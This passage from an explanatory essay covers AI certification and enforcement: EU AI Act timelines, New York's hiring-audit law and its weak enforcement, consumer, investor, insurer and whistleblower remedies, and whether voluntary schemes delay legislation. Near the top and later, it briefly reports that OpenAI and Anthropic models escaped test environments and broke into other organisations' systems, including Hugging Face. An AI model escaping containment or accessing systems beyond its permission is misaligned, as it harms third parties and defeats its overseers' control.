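These duties were originally due to apply to hiring tools from August 2, 2026, and some papers published that year still give the old date. The EU postponed them largely because the technical standards that providers were supposed to follow weren't ready. The delay gives vendors 16 more months, and some may get longer, because the Act generally covers a system that was on the market before the deadline only if its design later changes significantly. A vendor that sells its tool in November 2027 and then makes only minor updates could stay outside the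 high-risk rules for years.

The EU's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are already in force, but they don't involve a certificate. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary code of practice, which also calls for outside evaluators. A developer that signs the code can do without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified.

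Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has had the power to evaluate these models itself, appoint independent experts to help, restrict a model's sale and fine its developer. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly before the end of the month. Both companies had disclosed that their models escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations' systems.

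The case would test how far the law reaches. *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026) says some lawyers think a research exemption covers these tests. The Act does exempt research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing "in real world conditions". The models entered real organisations' systems, but the developers hadn't meant to test anything on them, so either side could have a reasonable argument. If the exemption applies, the EU's strongest enforcement powers wouldn't cover the stage of development at which several of the worst known incidents happened.

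### How New York's employers avoided the audit

New York City has the longest experience with compulsory AI audits. Since July 2023 it has enforced Local Law 144, which forbids employers to use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias in the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results, including how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group, and tell applicants that they use the tool.

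Hardly any employers seem to post their audit results or the notice to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Mika Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, much as a job applicant would. The students found audit results for 18 employers, under 5%, and the notice for 13.

The other 373 employers weren't necessarily breaking the law. Some may not use such tools, or may have posted their audit results somewhere the students didn't look. Others can legally avoid an audit because the law covers only software that "substantially assists or replaces" a person's judgement. The city's rules limit this to cases where the employer relies on the software's score alone, gives it more weight than anything else, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a human's. An employer whose recruiters give experience as much weight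 as the software's ranking can conclude that it needs no audit, and it doesn't have to tell anyone that it did so or why.

Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law, decided it was exempt or doesn't use such software. A rejected applicant can't tell either. She can complain to the city, but she would have to know that software ranked her and how much weight the recruiter gave it.

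Some employers paid for an audit and then did not publish it. Auditors told members of the same research group that these clients had seen poor results and withheld them on legal advice. Publishing a bad ratio gives every rejected applicant evidence for a discrimination lawsuit, while failing to publish it risks only a city fine.

The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) shows how small that risk was. The city's consumer and worker protection department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years. When the comptroller's staff tested the city's helpline, 75% of their calls about hiring tools didn't reach the right department. The department had also reviewed 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

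The fines sound trivial, at up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, but each day of illegal use counts as a new violation. A full year could cost an employer:

$500 + 364 × $1,500 = $546,500

If an audit costs $20,000 (an invented figure), an employer would save money by complying if its chance of paying the full fine were more than 4%. If the audit's results were bad and publishing them would add an expected $200,000 in legal costs, that chance would have to be about 40% for complying to save money. There were two complaints in two years, so the actual chance was presumably far below 4%.

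New York's enforcement therefore fails mostly because violations go undetected, while in Illinois a missing audit will be easy to spot but the penalty will be small. By the same calculation, the few published audits probably show better results than is typical, because employers with good results have the least to lose from publishing them.

New York could fix much of this without raising its fines. If every employer had to file either an audit or a signed statement that it doesn't need one, officials could look for suspicious statements instead of waiting for complaints. They could also ask vendors to list their customers in the city.

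### Enforcement without an AI law

A certificate that no AI law requires can still have legal force, because a company that advertises one is making a factual claim.

**Consumer protection law** punishes false claims of this kind. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive advertising. In 2024, it accused IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software, of claiming without evidence that its product was free of gender and racial bias. The company agreed not to make such claims without reliable tests to support them. Certifiers can be liable too. TRUSTe, whose privacy seal was more common on bad websites than good ones, told the public that it rechecked certified sites every year. The FTC alleged that it had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013, and TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle.

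European law is stricter about the seal itself. Traders may not display a quality mark without authorisation or claim an approval they haven't received. Since September 2026, an EU directive has also banned voluntary labels about a product's environmental or social qualities unless they come from a public authority or a proper certification scheme. Such a scheme must publish its requirements, provide for withdrawing the label, and have compliance monitored by someone independent of both the trader and the scheme's owner. The directive was written mainly for green labels, but its preamble includes equal treatment and ethical commitments among social qualities, so it might also cover a "fair AI" badge.

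Consumer law can enforce only what a company has claimed. A vendor that advertises "equal detection rates, within five points" takes a legal risk if the gap is eight points, but one that promises "AI you can trust" risks very little. For the same reason, the Accord may be easier to enforce than it looks. If a signatory publicly said it had hired an independent auditor when it hadn't, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive. The FTC would struggle to justify punishing a company for openly abandoning the promise.

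**Investors** can also sue if a listed company misleads them about an audit, and the securities regulator can investigate. Anthropic now sells shares to the public, so it faces both risks. The sums involved can be far larger than $3 million.

**Buyers** can write certification into their contracts. A bank could require the hiring tool's vendor to stay certified and hand over its full audit reports, and could reserve the right to end the contract if the vendor loses its certificate. In the United States, the False Claims Act also lets the government recover three times its losses from a contractor that lied to get paid. An employee who exposes the lie can receive up to 30% of the money. In 2022, the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne agreed to pay $9 million to settle claims that it had misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity rules, and the former employee who had sued received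 $2.61 million.

That case suggests that employees could help detect violations, since somebody inside a company usually knows when it has skipped a bias test. Illinois protects some employees who report violations but offers them no share of the fine, so a well-paid safety engineer still has much more to lose by reporting one than by keeping quiet.

**Insurers** can refuse to pay. In 2022, after an electronics manufacturer suffered a ransomware attack, Travelers asked a court to cancel its cyber policy because the manufacturer had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication. The manufacturer agreed to the cancellation. An AI insurer could treat a false statement about testing the same way. Since January 2026, American insurers have also been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from ordinary business liability policies. If many do so, vendors will need special cover,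 and the insurers who sell it can insist on a certificate. As with AIUC's scheme, this works only for harms that lead to claims.

**Withdrawing the certificate** is the certifier's own penalty. Under the rules for management systems such as ISO/IEC 42001, a certifier can suspend a certificate, usually for up to six months, and withdraw it if the company doesn't fix the problem. The company can't transfer a suspended certificate to another certifier, though nothing prevents it from applying for a new one elsewhere. If no customer asks for the certificate, the company can also let it lapse and save the fee.

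Withdrawing a certificate also loses the certifier a paying client, which may be why withdrawals are rare in schemes that depend on fees. A scheme should therefore publish how many certificates it suspends and withdraws, and why. If a certifier has not withdrawn any in ten years, buyers would then have reason to doubt that it enforces its standard.

People harmed by AI can also sue, with or without certification. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, under a Californian law on unauthorised access to computers. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Lawsuits may do more than audits to make developers careful, but they usually come after the harm. They are also better suited to victims who know who harmed them, as Hugging Face did once OpenAI had made it public.

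### Does certification support law or delay it?

Congress could settle many of these questions. As of December 4, its members had put forward three major proposals for regulating the most capable AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for some harm their models do to third parties. None has become law, and Trump continues to oppose federal legislation.

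Supporters of certification see it as groundwork for such laws. A legislature that wants to require audits needs auditors, methods and some idea of what a good result looks like, and voluntary schemes can supply them. The Accord's signatories argue something similar, writing that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg told reporters that the agreement was a start. There is some precedent for this, since companies' voluntary safety frameworks later became the model for legal duties in California, New York and the EU.

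Critics worry that a voluntary scheme removes the pressure for anything better. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR after the signing that the risks can be reduced only through "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race between developers. Duball describes the Accord as a stopgap for federal law. On the same day, Speaker Johnson said that fast-moving technology and the lack of consensus had made Congress's earlier proposals obsolete. Politicians who would prefer not to legislate can cite the Accord as a reason not to.

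Research on other industries offers some evidence for this fear. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz (2019) ran experiments with American voters, environmental activists and government officials. All three groups became less supportive of stricter pollution laws after reading about companies that had adopted fairly modest voluntary limits. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. Participants were reacting to descriptions of policies, and real politics has many more influences, but six rivals signing one document at the White House looks a lot like industry-wide participation.

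Whether a voluntary scheme is worth having depends partly on whether it is backed by outside checks and penalties. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's safety and environment programme, when it had no outside checks and no real penalties. Its members improved more slowly than other chemical companies. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American factories that had promised to police their own compliance with air pollution law. Factories were more likely to keep the promise if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily, and less likely to keep it if they had poor compliance records. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

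These findings fit both sides' arguments. Certification seems to work best as an addition to law, but voters seem to want less law once certification is in place. The risk is greatest for a scheme that is broad enough to reassure people but too weak to change what companies do. The Accord will remain close to that description until its auditors publish something.

Certification can also delay law by tying it to technical standards. The EU made its rules for high-risk AI systems depend on such standards, and the whole timetable slipped when the standards were late. A law that directly sets a few simple duties, such as publishing test results and reporting incidents, can take effect before a committee agrees on how to measure fairness.

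Illinois may soon have to choose between the two views. Its Act lets a developer satisfy the state's requirements by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state's emergency management agency has designated substantially equivalent. This would spare companies duplicate audits if Congress passed a strong law. But guidance doesn't need a vote in Congress, so the administration could issue the Accord's four layers as a guidance document and ask Illinois to accept it. The agency would then have to decide whether an audit that need not be published is equivalent to a public one.
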